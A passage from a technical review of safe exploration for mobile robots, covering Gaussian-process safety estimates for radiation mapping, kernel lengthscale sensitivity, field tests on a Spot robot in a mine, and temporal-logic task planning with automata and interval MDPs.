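For example, a robot might be in a corridor with three waypoints, the last at a corner from which it could see a new part of the building. If each waypoint has a 99.5% chance of being safe and p_min is 0.99, the robot cannot choose the corner, because the probability of reaching it safely is 0.995³, or 98.5%. The robot could safely go to the first waypoint, but that waypoint has almost no gain because the robot has already seen the whole corridor.

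Stephens et al. add what they call progression candidates. These are safe waypoints that offer too little gain to be worth visiting for what the robot would observe there, but are closer to an informative waypoint than anywhere the robot has been. The first waypoint in the corridor is one. If a low reading there raises the probability that each of the other two is safe to 99.9%, the chance of reaching the corner safely becomes 99.8%, and the robot can go there.

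The rule does not help in every such case. The corner counts as an informative candidate only if it already has more than a 99% chance of being safe. Otherwise, the robot has no reason to move closer to it, even if a reading from halfway down the corridor would have shown whether the corner is safe.

### Comparing ways to judge safety

Stephens et al. tested SafeEstMDP-Map in a physics simulation of the reactor room and the mine, with three radiation layouts in each. They compared it with two simpler explorers that scored their goals the same way but judged safety differently.

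The threshold explorer has no model of the hazard. When a reading exceeds a fixed fraction of the safety limit, the robot marks all neighbouring unvisited waypoints as unsafe and turns back. The tests used fractions of 0.3 and 0.8. The mean-prediction explorer uses the GP's predicted value at each waypoint but ignores its uncertainty. Each explorer ran 30 times on every layout.

| Explorer | Safety | Area explored |
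|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.3 of the limit | Safe on almost every run | Often less than SafeEstMDP-Map |
| Threshold at 0.8 of the limit | Many more accidents | More |
| Mean prediction | Frequent accidents | – |
| SafeEstMDP-Map | Accidents in some layouts | Best balance of area and safety |

The source of strength 2,000 in the reactor-room example shows why no single fraction works well. The level two metres from it is 500. If the limit is 1,000 and the fraction is 0.8, the robot continues from there, and its next step may take it to a level of 2,000. A fraction of 0.3 would have made it turn back in time, but would also make it turn back from a large room with a steady, harmless level of 400. A GP can distinguish the two situations to some extent, because the readings rise quickly only on the way to the source.

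Ignoring uncertainty is dangerous because the best guess for an unmeasured cell can be well below the limit even when the cell is unsafe. In the earlier GP calculation, an explorer that relied only on the mean prediction would enter a cell far from any measurement, despite a 16% chance that it was unsafe.

This is the article's most controlled comparison. The mean-prediction explorer chooses goals and plans several moves ahead just as SafeEstMDP-Map does, so the difference in accidents comes from whether the explorer uses the GP's uncertainty. SafeEstMDP-Map still had accidents in some layouts, which Stephens et al. attribute to a GP that did not fit the radiation well enough.

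The algorithm was also fast enough to use while the robot was moving. On maps of up to 150 waypoints, it evaluated dozens of possible goals per second. Most waypoints were ones the robot had visited or estimated to be almost certainly safe, so the EstMDP was usually not much larger than the network of waypoints.

### A walking robot in the Corsham mine

The researchers then tested SafeEstMDP-Map in the mine itself on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. The Oxford Robotics Institute describes the mine as having narrow corridors, physical obstacles and poor lighting. The researchers simulated the radiation to protect the team. A program calculated what a sensor would read at the robot's position. It got this position from a second copy of the positioning software, which had a complete map of the mine. Spot had to build its own map as it explored.

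In the run that Stephens et al. describe in detail, the robot began where radiation was low and even, so its first choices depended mainly on how much new space it could see. It went towards the more open side, found the corridor blocked, and turned back to explore in the other direction. It mapped an entire side room from one position without entering it. Later the readings began to rise, and the robot mostly advanced one waypoint at a time or measured at other waypoints near the edge of the explored area. The run ended when it judged all the waypoints ahead unsafe and the unvisited ones behind it, though safe, offered too little new space.

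The robot completed three runs, all with the same radiation layout. It explored 348, 322 and 345 of about 400 accessible square metres (80% to 87%) and never exceeded the radiation limit. These runs are good evidence that the algorithm can plan quickly enough on a real robot and work with a map that is still incomplete. They are much weaker evidence of safety, because three runs with one layout would probably not reveal an occasional failure, and the simulated radiation followed an inverse-square formula that left out the effect of rock walls.

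## What the safety guarantees depend on

SafeMDP's theorem covers a whole run, while Stephens et al. require a 99% chance of safety before their robot sets off for a goal. Both safety claims rely on a Gaussian process and are only as reliable as its uncertainty estimates. Those estimates depend on a kernel that has to suit a hazard nobody has measured yet. SafeMDP's guarantee also depends on how many standard deviations of error the agent allows for.

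### The multiplier in the theorem and in the experiment

SafeMDP's range for the feature is the GP's prediction plus or minus √β_t standard deviations, and its theorem requires

β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ)

Suppose the agent has taken 100 readings, the permitted failure probability δ is 0.05, and the information term γ_t is 1. The logarithm of 100/0.05 is 7.6 and its cube is about 439, so β_t is about 132,000 plus 2B. Unless the bound B is very large, the range extends about 363 standard deviations either side of the prediction. The range is even wider for the reactor room, where a single reading provides about 3.5 units of information, so γ_t is greater than 1.

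A robot could not explore with a range this wide. In the earlier example with one measurement, the reading was 2 units below the limit and the standard deviation there was 0.10. A range of 363 standard deviations extends 36 units, so the robot could not certify even the cell it had just measured as safe. It would need more than 300 readings there, and the multiplier would keep growing as it took them.

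In their experiment, Turchetta and colleagues fixed β_t at 2, which gives a confidence interval of only 1.4 standard deviations on either side of the GP's mean. They explain that a guarantee over many steps makes the agent conservative, because each step into new territory uses up part of a "probability budget". They chose the fixed value to aim for safety in each round rather than over the whole run. Under the GP model, a state that only just passes the safety test has about an 8% chance of being unsafe.

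Fixed multipliers are common. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that every implementation they know of SafeOpt, the method SafeMDP grew out of, uses a shortcut of this kind. They tested a multiplier of two standard deviations on 100 random functions, giving the GP the same kernel that generated them. On average, the true function left the GP's range at one or more points in 27% of the data sets. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, and 2,862 of those runs tried an unsafe setting.

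Much of the theorem's caution comes from loose mathematics, so there is room between 1.4 and 363. Fiedler and colleagues use a newer bound that a computer can evaluate from the readings. For a noise variance λ below 1, the multiplier is

B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) − 2 ln δ)

Here B bounds the norm instead of its square, R is the size of the noise, K is the GP's matrix of kernel values, and det is the determinant. With the settings of the one-measurement example and δ at 0.05, the term after B is at most 22 after 100 readings, wherever the agent takes them. When Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt with this multiplier and the true norm, none of 10,000 runs on the same function failed.

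### One decision, one goal, one mission

A probability of 0.99 means little until we know what it covers.

| What the probability covers | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| One round of exploration | SafeMDP's experiment |
| Reaching one goal, or returning from it | SafeEstMDP-Process |
| Every state in the whole run | SafeMDP's theorem |

If a robot makes 50 independent decisions, each with a 0.99 chance of ending safely, the chance that all of them end safely is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. If the failures may be linked in an unknown way, that chance is only guaranteed to be at least 0.50, because fifty 1% risks can add up to 50%.

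SafeEstMDP-Process requires a 0.99 probability of safety separately for the way out and the way back, so a single round trip can carry a risk of almost 2%. The rule allows this risk again each time the robot picks a new goal. Giving travel cost more weight makes the robot pick new goals more often, which can weaken the safety guarantee for the whole mission.

The figure of 0.61 is what the rule permits, not a forecast, because the robot's score favours goals with some safety to spare.

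Raising the guarantee for 50 decisions to 95% would require a safety probability of about 0.999 per decision. For a single cell, the predicted level would have to be 3.1 standard deviations below the limit instead of 2.3. This modest increase in the margin would be enough if the GP's probabilities are right and the EstMDP's independence approximation doesn't weaken the guarantee. But a stricter threshold cannot make up for a kernel that badly underestimates how fast the hazard can change.

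### Half a metre of lengthscale

Stephens et al. tested this by running SafeEstMDP-Process with three lengthscales on the simulated radiation layouts, 400 times each. The last column of the table, which is calculated rather than reported in the article, gives the highest predicted level at which the robot could enter a cell one metre from a single reading when the limit is 1,000.

| Lengthscale | Runs that broke the limit | Exploration | Highest acceptable prediction |
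|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | – | Under 20% of the safe area in almost all runs | 248 |
| 2.0 m | 0.5% | More | 334 |
| 2.5 m | 3.25% | Most | 408 |

The robot hardly leaves its starting area with the shortest lengthscale. With the longest, it explores well but breaks the limit in 13 of 400 runs. These lengthscales differ by only a metre, and in an unfamiliar room there is no radiation map to help choose between them.

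The 0.5% is two runs. It is compatible with the main comparison with SafeMDP, which had no violations at the same lengthscale, because a true failure rate of 0.5% would produce no failures in 400 runs about 13% of the time.

A long lengthscale can also mean that SafeMDP's theorem does not cover the hazard, because the theorem assumes that the feature has a finite norm. With a squared-exponential kernel and a lengthscale of two metres, a bell-shaped hot spot has no finite norm if its own lengthscale is below about 1.4 metres, so no value of B would be high enough. Fiedler and colleagues warn that this mismatch can occur even with the right type of kernel.

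The ocean tests raise a different doubt about the kernel. Budd notes that the standard kernel models currents as varying in the same way everywhere and in every direction, which is not true of real currents, and that an ordinary GP can predict currents in which water appears from nowhere. The kernel worked well enough on three small areas of sea, but Budd expects a more suitable one would let the vehicle explore more of the safe water.

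### Why the logarithm of radiation works better

In the radiation tests, the GP models the logarithm of the radiation level. For the source of strength 2,000, the level rises by about 10 between eight and seven metres away, and by 1,500 between two metres and one. The second increase is 157 times the first, and no single lengthscale and variance suits both. On the log scale, the increases are 0.27 and 1.39, a ratio of about five, so the field is still uneven but fits the kernel's assumptions much better.

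Modeling radiation on a log scale also suits the sensor. Radiation detectors usually have a percentage accuracy, so their absolute error grows with the radiation level. On the log scale, a 3% error is the same size at every level, which matches the GP's assumption of constant noise. The log scale also rules out negative radiation, to which an ordinary GP assigns some probability.

Stephens et al. repeated the lengthscale test without the logarithm, with 200 runs per setting. The robot broke the limit significantly more often. The safety rule and the planner had not changed, so the difference came from the model of the hazard.

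### Learning the kernel from safe places only

One response is to let the robot adjust the kernel as it explores. This often works in ordinary Bayesian optimisation. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports good results in many applications from repeatedly choosing the kernel settings that make the readings so far most probable.

Budd tried the same method in safe exploration, and it eventually led the robot into danger. The robot takes readings only in places it has classified as safe. In the reactor room, these tend to be far from the sources, where the level changes slowly. A kernel fitted to such readings underestimates how fast the level can rise elsewhere. The GP's predictions become more confident and the robot moves closer to the sources, but its new readings still come from the safe side. Eventually, the GP predicts that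 a path through an unsafe area is safe enough. Budd found that tighter limits on the kernel's settings delay this failure but leave less for the robot to learn.

The problem also arises outside radiation. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, expect unsafe regions to be exactly where a function stops being smooth. Their example is a system that multiplies its distance from a target by a constant at each step. With a constant of 0.9999 the system approaches the target, and with 1.0001 it moves further and further away. Experiments with stable constants would give little warning of how sharply performance falls once the constant exceeds 1.

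The review also reports that favouring longer lengthscales has shown great potential in ordinary optimisation, even with many parameters. A robot near a radiation source, however, needs a bias towards shorter lengthscales.

Budd suggests averaging over several plausible kernels instead of choosing one. Suppose a robot gives equal weight to lengthscales of 1.5 and 2.5 metres, and the predicted level one metre from a reading is 408. With the longer lengthscale, the cell has a 1% chance of being unsafe. With the shorter one it has about a 6.7% chance, so the average is nearly 4% and the robot stays out. The extra computation would be small, because solving the EstMDP takes most of the time. But Budd did not test the idea, and if the robot updated the weights on the two kernels as it went, it would again learn only from safe places.

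### A source behind a wall

Some hazards change too abruptly for any of these kernels. Suppose a wall shields a corridor from a strong source, so that the level is a steady 150 along the corridor but jumps to 1,500 one step past the end of the wall. After several readings near 150, the GP predicts about 150 for the next cell. Even if the GP were as uncertain as it would be after a single reading, the limit of 1,000 would be four standard deviations above that prediction on the log scale. The GP therefore gives the next cell about a 1 in 36,000 chance of being dangerous, and the robot enters it.

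A lengthscale short enough to allow for a jump in the safety feature would apply everywhere, so the robot would barely move. Turchetta and colleagues give a discontinuous feature as their example of a case where safety is impossible without prior knowledge.

However, the robot knows where the walls are. Budd proposes using its map to set the GP's prior mean (the level predicted before any readings) higher in corners and behind obstacles. The robot would then approach the end of a wall cautiously without becoming more cautious in open space. It is an open question whether this can be done in a principled way, and engineers have little experience with it. Only three of the 110 hardware studies in the review used a prior mean other than zero or a constant.

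### Doing without a guess about smoothness

The newer multiplier still contains B, the bound on the norm, and setting B too low is dangerous. Fiedler and colleagues entered a norm of 2.5 instead of the true 10, and 1,338 of 10,000 runs failed, although δ allowed only 1%. Setting B too high widens the ranges until the agent gets stuck. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that engineers currently cannot derive a bound on the norm from what they typically know about a system.

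Fiedler and colleagues' remedy, LoSBO, takes the GP out of the safety decision. It certifies a point x from a reading y at x′ if

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where E is the largest possible error in a reading and L is the Lipschitz constant. If both bounds are correct, every setting the algorithm tries is certain to be safe. The GP only decides which safe setting to try next, so an engineer can tune it freely.

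The drawback is that LoSBO is not guaranteed to explore everything it could. L also has to come from prior knowledge, because estimating it would take experiments that must themselves be safe. An engineer can at least relate L to a familiar quantity, how fast the level can change per metre. CoLSAFE-MDP, the algorithm by Murali and colleagues, applies a similar idea to a robot that has to travel between readings. Neither method helps with the shielded source, where L would have to be large enough to cover the jump in level at the wall.

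Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm but estimate it from data. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings so far and calculates the norm of each. It discards up to about 80 of the largest norms and uses the largest remaining one as its bound. In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the bound was too low for two. The algorithm also estimates separate bounds for small regions around its readings, so that rough behaviour of the function far away does not make it needlessly cautious.

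On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt failed when the assumed norm was 1 and did not find the best setting in time when it was 25. The new algorithm found the best setting without a failure. An earlier method, *PACSBO* (2024), also estimated the norm, but Tokmak and colleagues add a proof that their algorithm is safe. The proof assumes that the true function's norm behaves like those of the random functions, which nobody can check in advance. With the settings used in the experiments, the proof guarantees a safe run with a probability of only about 89%.

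Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019) proposed another approach, steadily shortening the lengthscale so that the model eventually allows for the true function. This suits ordinary optimisation better than safe exploration, because the agent may act on a wrong model before the lengthscale is short enough. *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2026) adds that the schedule does not depend on the data and leads to too much exploration.

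*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) presents the most promising idea so far for features that jump. The user supplies a procedure for generating random functions, which can include sudden steps. The algorithm draws many functions that agree with the readings and uses their highest and lowest values at each point as its range. It needs neither a norm nor a Lipschitz constant. For the shielded source, an engineer could in principle generate radiation maps with sources in random places behind the known walls.

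This method needs many samples. In an example with 1,000 points, the standard calculation required 21,338 functions, while a newer one needed 1,877 draws in all. The guarantee also covers each round separately. The algorithm tuned the controller of a real pendulum for 20 rounds without a violation, but it guaranteed only a 90% chance of safety in each round. If the rounds were independent, that would guarantee only a 12% chance that all 20 were safe. The guarantee also depends on the engineer's recipe for generating random maps. If the maps never include a source behind that wall, the range will not include one either. The researchers leave the effect of a wrong recipe to future work.

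## Temporal-logic tasks when the labels are known

A robot in the reactor room might have the task "collect a sample, then report at the relay, and never enter high radiation". A threshold on the safety feature can express the last part, but not the first two, because they depend on the order of events. Suppose two robots visit the same safe cells, but one reaches the sample site before the relay and the other reaches it after. Only the first reports with a sample, but a rule that accepts or rejects each cell separately cannot distinguish the two runs. Making the relay the goal of a reach-avoid problem doesn't help either, because the robot could drive straight there without a sample.

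Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express such tasks. It describes what has to happen over a whole run, using labels instead of places.

### Labels and operators

A labelling function L gives the set of labels that are true in each state, such as {sample} at the sample site or {high} in a cell with high radiation. As the robot moves, it produces a sequence of these sets, and an LTL formula is either true or false of the sequence. Formulas combine labels with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and four main operators for time:

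| Operator | When it is true |
|---|---|
| X p ("next") | p is true at the next step |
| F p ("eventually") | p is true now or at some later step |
| G p ("always") | p is true now and at every later step |
| p U q ("until") | q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that |

The robot's task is then

F (sample ∧ F relay) ∧ G ¬high

No finite run can show that the robot has satisfied this formula, because a robot that has delivered its report could still drive into high radiation later. If the mission ends with the report, a better formula is

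¬high U (sample ∧ (¬high U (relay ∧ ¬high)))

The robot must now avoid high radiation until it has the sample, and then until it has reported, including at the relay itself.

This second formula is co-safe, which means that every run that satisfies it has a finite beginning that guarantees success, whatever happens afterwards. A task such as "keep visiting both rooms forever" is not co-safe. A 2025 chapter, *Specification-Guided Safe Learning for Robotic Systems*, gives a grammar that produces only co-safe formulas by leaving out "always" and allowing "not" only directly before a label.

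### A formula as a small machine

A planner needs to know how much of the task the robot has already done. For a co-safe formula, software can build a finite automaton that keeps track of this. The automaton has a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of accepting states and a rule δ that gives its next state from its current state and the labels it reads. The sample task needs four states:

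| Current state | Reads "high" | Reads "sample" | Reads "relay" | Reads no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sample | Failed | Has sample | No sample | No sample |
| Has sample | Failed | Has sample | Done | Has sample |
| Done (accepting) | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The table assumes that no cell has two labels. A robot that reaches the relay without a sample stays in "no sample" and can still complete the task, but one that enters high radiation before reporting fails permanently.

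The planner then combines the automaton with the MDP. Each state of this product is a pair (s, q), where s is the robot's location and q is the automaton's state. Its transition function is

T((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = T(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

The robot moves with the same probabilities as before, and the automaton updates its state using the labels of the cell where the robot arrives. The task is now a reach-avoid problem over pairs of a cell and an automaton state. The goal set contains all pairs whose automaton state is "done", and the forbidden set contains those where it is "failed". An ordinary MDP planner can solve this problem because each pair includes everything about the past that matters to the task.

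### The product for four places

In a made-up example, a robot can be at its base, the sample site, the relay or a hot cell with high radiation. The road between the base and the relay is safe in both directions. The drive from the base to the sample site has a 5% chance of ending in the hot cell. From the sample site, the robot can drive directly to the relay or return to the base. The chance of ending in the hot cell is 10% on the drive to the relay and 2% on the drive back to the base.

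Four places and four automaton states make 16 pairs, but only six matter if the robot stops when it has succeeded or failed.

| Place | Automaton state | Best action | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No sample | Drive to the sample site | 0.931 |
| Relay | No sample | Return to the base | 0.931 |
| Sample site | Has sample | Return to the base | 0.98 |
| Base | Has sample | Drive to the relay | 1 |
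| Relay | Done | – | 1 |
| Hot cell | Failed | – | 0 |

At the sample site, going back through the base succeeds with probability 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, compared with 0.9 for the direct road. From the start, the probability of success is 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931. The base appears twice in the table with different best actions. A policy that depended only on the robot's location would have to choose the same action both times, so it could never take this route.

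The exploration algorithms of Stephens et al. already use this construction. They encode each reach-avoid problem in the EstMDP as a co-safe formula and solve it with software from PRISM. The formula is ¬F U (G ∧ ¬F), where F and G here denote the forbidden and goal sets. Its automaton needs only three states, which represent a run in progress, a success and a failure. The automaton for the sample task would need four, so the underwater vehicle's 3,888 EstMDP states would become at most 15,552 pairs.

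### Tasks that never end

Planners use a deterministic Rabin automaton for a patrol, because a patrol has no final step and reaching an accepting state once is not enough for success. The automaton has one or more pairs of sets of states, each with a good set and a bad set. A run succeeds if, for at least one pair, it visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often.

To plan with this condition, the planner searches the product for end components. An end component is a set of states and actions within which the robot can stay forever and reach every state from every other. If a component contains a good state and no bad state from the same pair, a robot inside it can satisfy the formula. The planner therefore only has to get the robot into such a component, which is again a problem of reaching a goal set.

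In the worst case, the automaton's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but the automata for many practical tasks have only a few dozen states.

### A near-optimal policy without safe learning

The product assumes that the agent knows its transition probabilities. In *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, Fu and Topcu (2014) let the agent learn these probabilities. The agent still knows the states, the actions and the labels of every state, and it always knows its current state.

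The agent counts how often each action leads to each state, and treats a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough. Like R-max, it is optimistic about unknown states: it merges them all into one imaginary state that counts as success. It then follows the policy most likely to succeed within T steps in this model. This policy either is nearly optimal or has a substantial chance of taking the agent to an unknown state, where it collects new data.

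Fu and Topcu prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's chance of satisfying the formula within T steps is within 3ε of the best possible chance over unlimited time. T must be long enough that the best policy's chance of satisfying the formula within T steps is within ε of its chance over unlimited time. The number of steps the agent needs is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ.

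The size of the automaton does not appear in that bound. The agent already knows how the automaton works, so what it learns about driving from one cell to the next applies whether or not it has a sample. A larger automaton still makes planning slower, and a longer task may need a larger T.

The experiments use a looser test than the proof needs. The proof requires each estimated probability to be within ε/(NT) of the true one, where N is the number of states. Fu and Topcu's test compares this tolerance with the variance of the estimate, but the likely size of an error depends on the standard deviation. In their eight-state example, the agent took 274,968 steps with a tolerance of 0.01 and 136,403 with 0.02. Doubling the tolerance halved the number of steps, whereas a test based on the standard deviation would have cut it to about a quarter. The policies were still good, and the largest error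 was 0.00445 even with a tolerance of 0.05.

In a second experiment, a robot on a 10-by-10 grid had to keep visiting three cells in order while avoiding unsafe ones. It reached the intended cell 90% to 95% of the time on pavement and 75% to 80% of the time on sand. It found the best policy after 155,089 steps and about 27 minutes of computing.

A real rover could not learn this way. The formula's safety requirement applies only to the final policy, not to learning. The agent stops learning only when it knows every state, including the unsafe ones, so it must enter those repeatedly to learn how its actions work there. At first it also heads toward them, because it treats every unknown state as a success. When it seems to be stuck, the algorithm can restart it in a random state.

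### Doing the task while keeping a way home

*Online Planning of Uncertain MDPs under Temporal Tasks and Safe-Return Constraints* (Zhang and Guo, 2023) adds Moldovan and Abbeel's return requirement. The robot has an outbound policy for the task and a return policy that leads to a fixed set of home states. It needs both because a robot with a task such as patrolling forever cannot also go home and stay there.

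The robot starts with a belief about its transition probabilities and updates it after each move. It looks for the cheapest outbound policy that meets two conditions on average over this belief:

- The probability of satisfying the formula is at least χ_o.
- The probability of getting home is at least χ_r.

Zhang and Guo check both conditions with Moldovan and Abbeel's penalised average model, which gives a lower bound on each probability. They also keep the exploration bonus and the replanning after every move.

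The return condition covers only a recall after the next move, so the risk can add up over a mission, as it does with Moldovan and Abbeel's replanning. With χ_r at 0.8, the robot could make three moves in a row that each have a known 20% chance of trapping it, leaving a 51% chance of getting home.

Zhang and Guo simulated a vehicle in a forest after a wildfire. It had to keep finding injured people, take each one to a base station and refill its water tank, but it could not visit a reservoir while carrying a person. It also had to avoid fire, obstacles, and hills and valleys it could not get out of. It started with a coarse aerial map, and its sensors were less accurate at longer distances. The automaton had 21 states, so its product with the 400-state MDP had 8,400 states. The required probabilities were 0.9 for the task and 0.8 for the return.

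| Edges in the product | Safety, with return condition | Task success, with return condition | Safety, without | Task success, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76,000 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 210,000 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1.4 million | 0.93 | 0.97 | – | – |

As with Moldovan and Abbeel's rover, the safety condition made the robot better at its task, because a robot trapped in a valley cannot rescue anyone. But the only baseline was the same planner without the condition, so the results do not show how the method compares with other safe exploration methods. Building the product was the slowest step, taking 210 seconds on the largest map, compared with 7.8 seconds for planning.

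### From a learned drift to an interval of probabilities

Counting transitions separately for each cell ignores the fact that neighbouring cells often affect a robot in similar ways. Jiang, Zhao and Coogan (2022), in *Safe Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Planning via Interval MDP Abstraction*, use a GP to learn how the ground pushes the robot off course. The robot's position x changes according to

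x[k+1] = f(x[k]) + u[k] + g(x[k]) + ν[k]

where f is the part of the dynamics that the robot knows, u is its control, g is the unknown drift and ν is random noise with a known distribution. After each move, the robot subtracts f and u from its new position, which leaves a noisy reading of g.

Jiang and colleagues divide the space into rectangular cells with known labels. To move to a cell with centre c, the robot uses the control u = c − f(x) − ĝ(x), where ĝ is the GP's estimate of the drift. It therefore lands at

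c + (g(x) − ĝ(x)) + ν

The error in brackets is epistemic, and the noise is aleatoric. The GP gives a bound γ on the error, equal to β standard deviations. The error can lie anywhere within this bound, so the probability that a move ends in a given cell is known only as a range. An MDP with such ranges in place of exact probabilities is called an interval MDP.

In the paper's experiment, each cell is one unit wide, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and never exceeds 0.2. These settings give the following ranges along one direction.

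| Error bound γ | Probability of landing in the target cell | Probability of landing in the next cell along |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (no data) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.86 to 1 | 0 to 0.14 |
| 0.3 or less | 1 | 0 |

At 0.3, the largest error and the largest noise add up to 0.5, exactly half a cell. Since β is 2 in the experiment, the GP's standard deviation has to fall from 0.45 to 0.15 before the robot can fully rely on a move.

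### Planning for the worst and best cases

The planner builds the product as before and computes two probabilities of satisfying the formula. For the lower one, it sets every transition probability to the value in its range that is worst for the robot, and for the upper one, to the value that is best.

Jiang, Zhao and Coogan, in *Local-Global Interval MDPs for Efficient Motion Planning with Learnable Uncertainty*, give an example with four cells: a start, a hazard, a goal and an unlabelled cell between the start and the goal. Each move reaches its target with a probability between 0.75 and 1, and ends in each of the other three cells with a probability between 0 and 0.2. In the worst case, the target gets 0.75, the hazard gets 0.2 and the remaining 0.05 goes to the next-worst cell, which is the start. The lower probabilities therefore satisfy

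v_middle = 0.75 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.05 × v_start

v_start = 0.75 × v_middle + 0.2 × 0 + 0.05 × v_start

which gives 0.781 for the middle cell and 0.616 for the start. The upper probability is 1 for both. If the task required a probability of 0.9, the robot could neither rely on its plan nor rule the task out, so it would need more data.

### Exploring without breaking the formula

The robot in the 2022 method repeats a cycle. If the lower probability is high enough, it carries out the task. If even the upper probability is too low, it stops, because no amount of data would help. Otherwise it looks for a safe place to collect readings:

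1. It marks every product state whose upper probability is zero as a failure state.
2. It removes every action that has any possibility of leading to a failure state. A state with no actions left becomes a failure state too, and the robot repeats this step until nothing changes.
3. It finds the end components in what remains. Among those it is certain to reach, it chooses the one whose cells are most strongly correlated with the goal cell under the GP's kernel.
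4. It drives around that component for a fixed number of steps, updates the GP and recalculates the ranges.

Better estimates of the drift let the robot keep more actions in the second step, so the region it can explore grows towards the goal. Jiang and colleagues choose the component by its correlation with the goal because readings there should reduce the uncertainty near the goal the most.

If the GP's error bounds are correct, the robot never enters a failure state while it explores, but it may still lose the chance to finish its task. An upper probability above zero means only that a state might lead to the goal, and the method does not require that the robot be able to go back. The robot could pass through a one-way opening and then learn that the goal is unreachable from the other side.

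The second step is as strict as the rule in Safe Stochastic Explorer and fails in the same way under Gaussian noise, which the theory allows. In the four-cell example, every move has up to a 20% chance of ending in the hazard, so the robot would have to remove all its actions.

### What a calculated probability of 1 means

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on a five-by-five grid with the formula ¬Haz U Goal, which means "avoid hazards until you reach the goal". At first, the robot could safely explore only the two left-hand columns. In all ten runs, it calculated that it could complete the task with probability 1, after an average of 15 rounds of 250 steps each. Computation took 74 seconds on average.

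That probability is only as reliable as the GP's error bounds. The paper gives a formula for β that depends on a bound on the drift's norm, but the experiment sets β to 2. In *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues (2025) point out that, strictly speaking, approximating such parameters informally invalidates the guarantees. They derive bounds for the constants that a valid error bound needs. However, their method checks a system against a temporal-logic formula using a fixed dataset, so it does not have to collect data safely.

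The test was also favourable to the GP, because Jiang and colleagues generated the true drift from the same kernel that the robot used.

The 2025 chapter extends the method to all of LTL by replacing accepting states with accepting end components. Both of its experiments use co-safe formulas, so neither tests the extension. In the more complex experiment, the robot had to pass either checkpoint A, which was surrounded by hazards, or checkpoints B1 and then B2 before going to the goal. It chose B1 and B2 and finished learning in seven rounds of 50 steps.

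The formula for this task contains B1 ∧ X B2, which taken literally requires the robot to reach B2 on the next step after B1. "B1 and later B2" would be written B1 ∧ F B2. A planner would try to satisfy either formula as written, so an engineer has to check that the formula matches the intended task.

The product in that experiment was about 12 times as large as in the simple one, but the computation took 44 times as long, at just over 35 minutes. The local-global method reduces the computing time by dividing the map into regions and planning for one region at a time. In the four-cell example, it gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.563 instead of 0.781 and 0.616. These are still valid lower bounds, but a robot that relies on them may need to collect more data before starting its task.

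### Hazards the robot already knows about

Fu and Topcu, like Jiang and colleagues, give the robot the complete labelling function at the start. Jiang and colleagues' robot, for example, has to discover how the ground will push it but already knows which cells are hazards. Knowing the labels in advance is reasonable for a relay or a charging station, since someone put it there and knows where it is, but not for "radiation is high here", because the robot would need the radiation map it is supposed to make.

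Zhang and Guo's robot is a partial exception. It is given the labels each cell might have but not their probabilities, which it estimates and updates from its sensor readings. But it estimates each cell separately, so detecting high radiation in one cell does not raise the estimated probability of high radiation in the next.

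## Temporal-logic tasks when the labels must be discovered

A robot that has to discover the labels can understand its task and still not know whether it has completed it.

Suppose the robot must collect a sample and report at the relay without ever entering high radiation, and it is 90% sure that it sampled the right site. When it reaches the relay, the automaton that tracks the task is in "done" with probability 0.9 and in "no sample" with probability 0.1. The robot has to decide whether to stop or go back and check. The product construction for known labels doesn't cover this decision because it assumes that the robot always knows the automaton's state.

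Some labeling errors are much more harmful than others. A robot that mistakes an ordinary cell for the sample site only wastes a trip, provided it discovers the error in time. But if it enters a hot cell that it mistook for a safe one, it permanently violates the "never" clause.

The robot has to respect the formula while it is still finding out where the labels are, because exploring can itself break the task. *Concurrent Semantic Search and Mission Execution for LTL Missions in Unknown Environments* (Salanova, Morilla and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated household robot that had to visit two objects in order and stay away from a third. When the robot explored the whole home before planning, it failed in all 36 runs, coming too close to the forbidden object in 27 and breaking the required order in the other nine.

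### A copter that explores for a rover

*Collaborative rover-copter path planning and exploration with temporal logic specifications* (Hashimoto, Tsumagari and Ushio, 2021) pairs a rover, which carries out a co-safe task, with a small helicopter, which explores ahead of it and can fly over obstacles. The transition probabilities of both vehicles are known, but the labels that hold in each cell are not.

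For each cell and label, the vehicles share a belief, which is the probability that the label is true in that cell. Each sensor reading is a "yes" or a "no" and is correct with probability β. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" multiplies the odds of the label by β/(1 − β), and a "no" divides them by the same factor. If β is 0.9 and the label starts at even odds, the belief is 0.9 after one "yes" and 0.988 after two. A "no" then brings it back to 0.9.

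The sensors are less accurate at a distance. In the experiment, the copter's sensor is right 90% of the time about the cell below it, about 73% of the time two cells away, and 50% of the time four cells away, which is no better than chance. The rover's sensor is always right about the rover's own cell but only 78% of the time about the next one, so the rover may not detect an obstacle with certainty until it enters the obstacle's cell.

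To plan, the rover uses a product of cells x and automaton states q, in which the automaton's next state is now random:

T((x, q), a, (x′, q′)) = T(x, a, x′) · B(x, q → q′)

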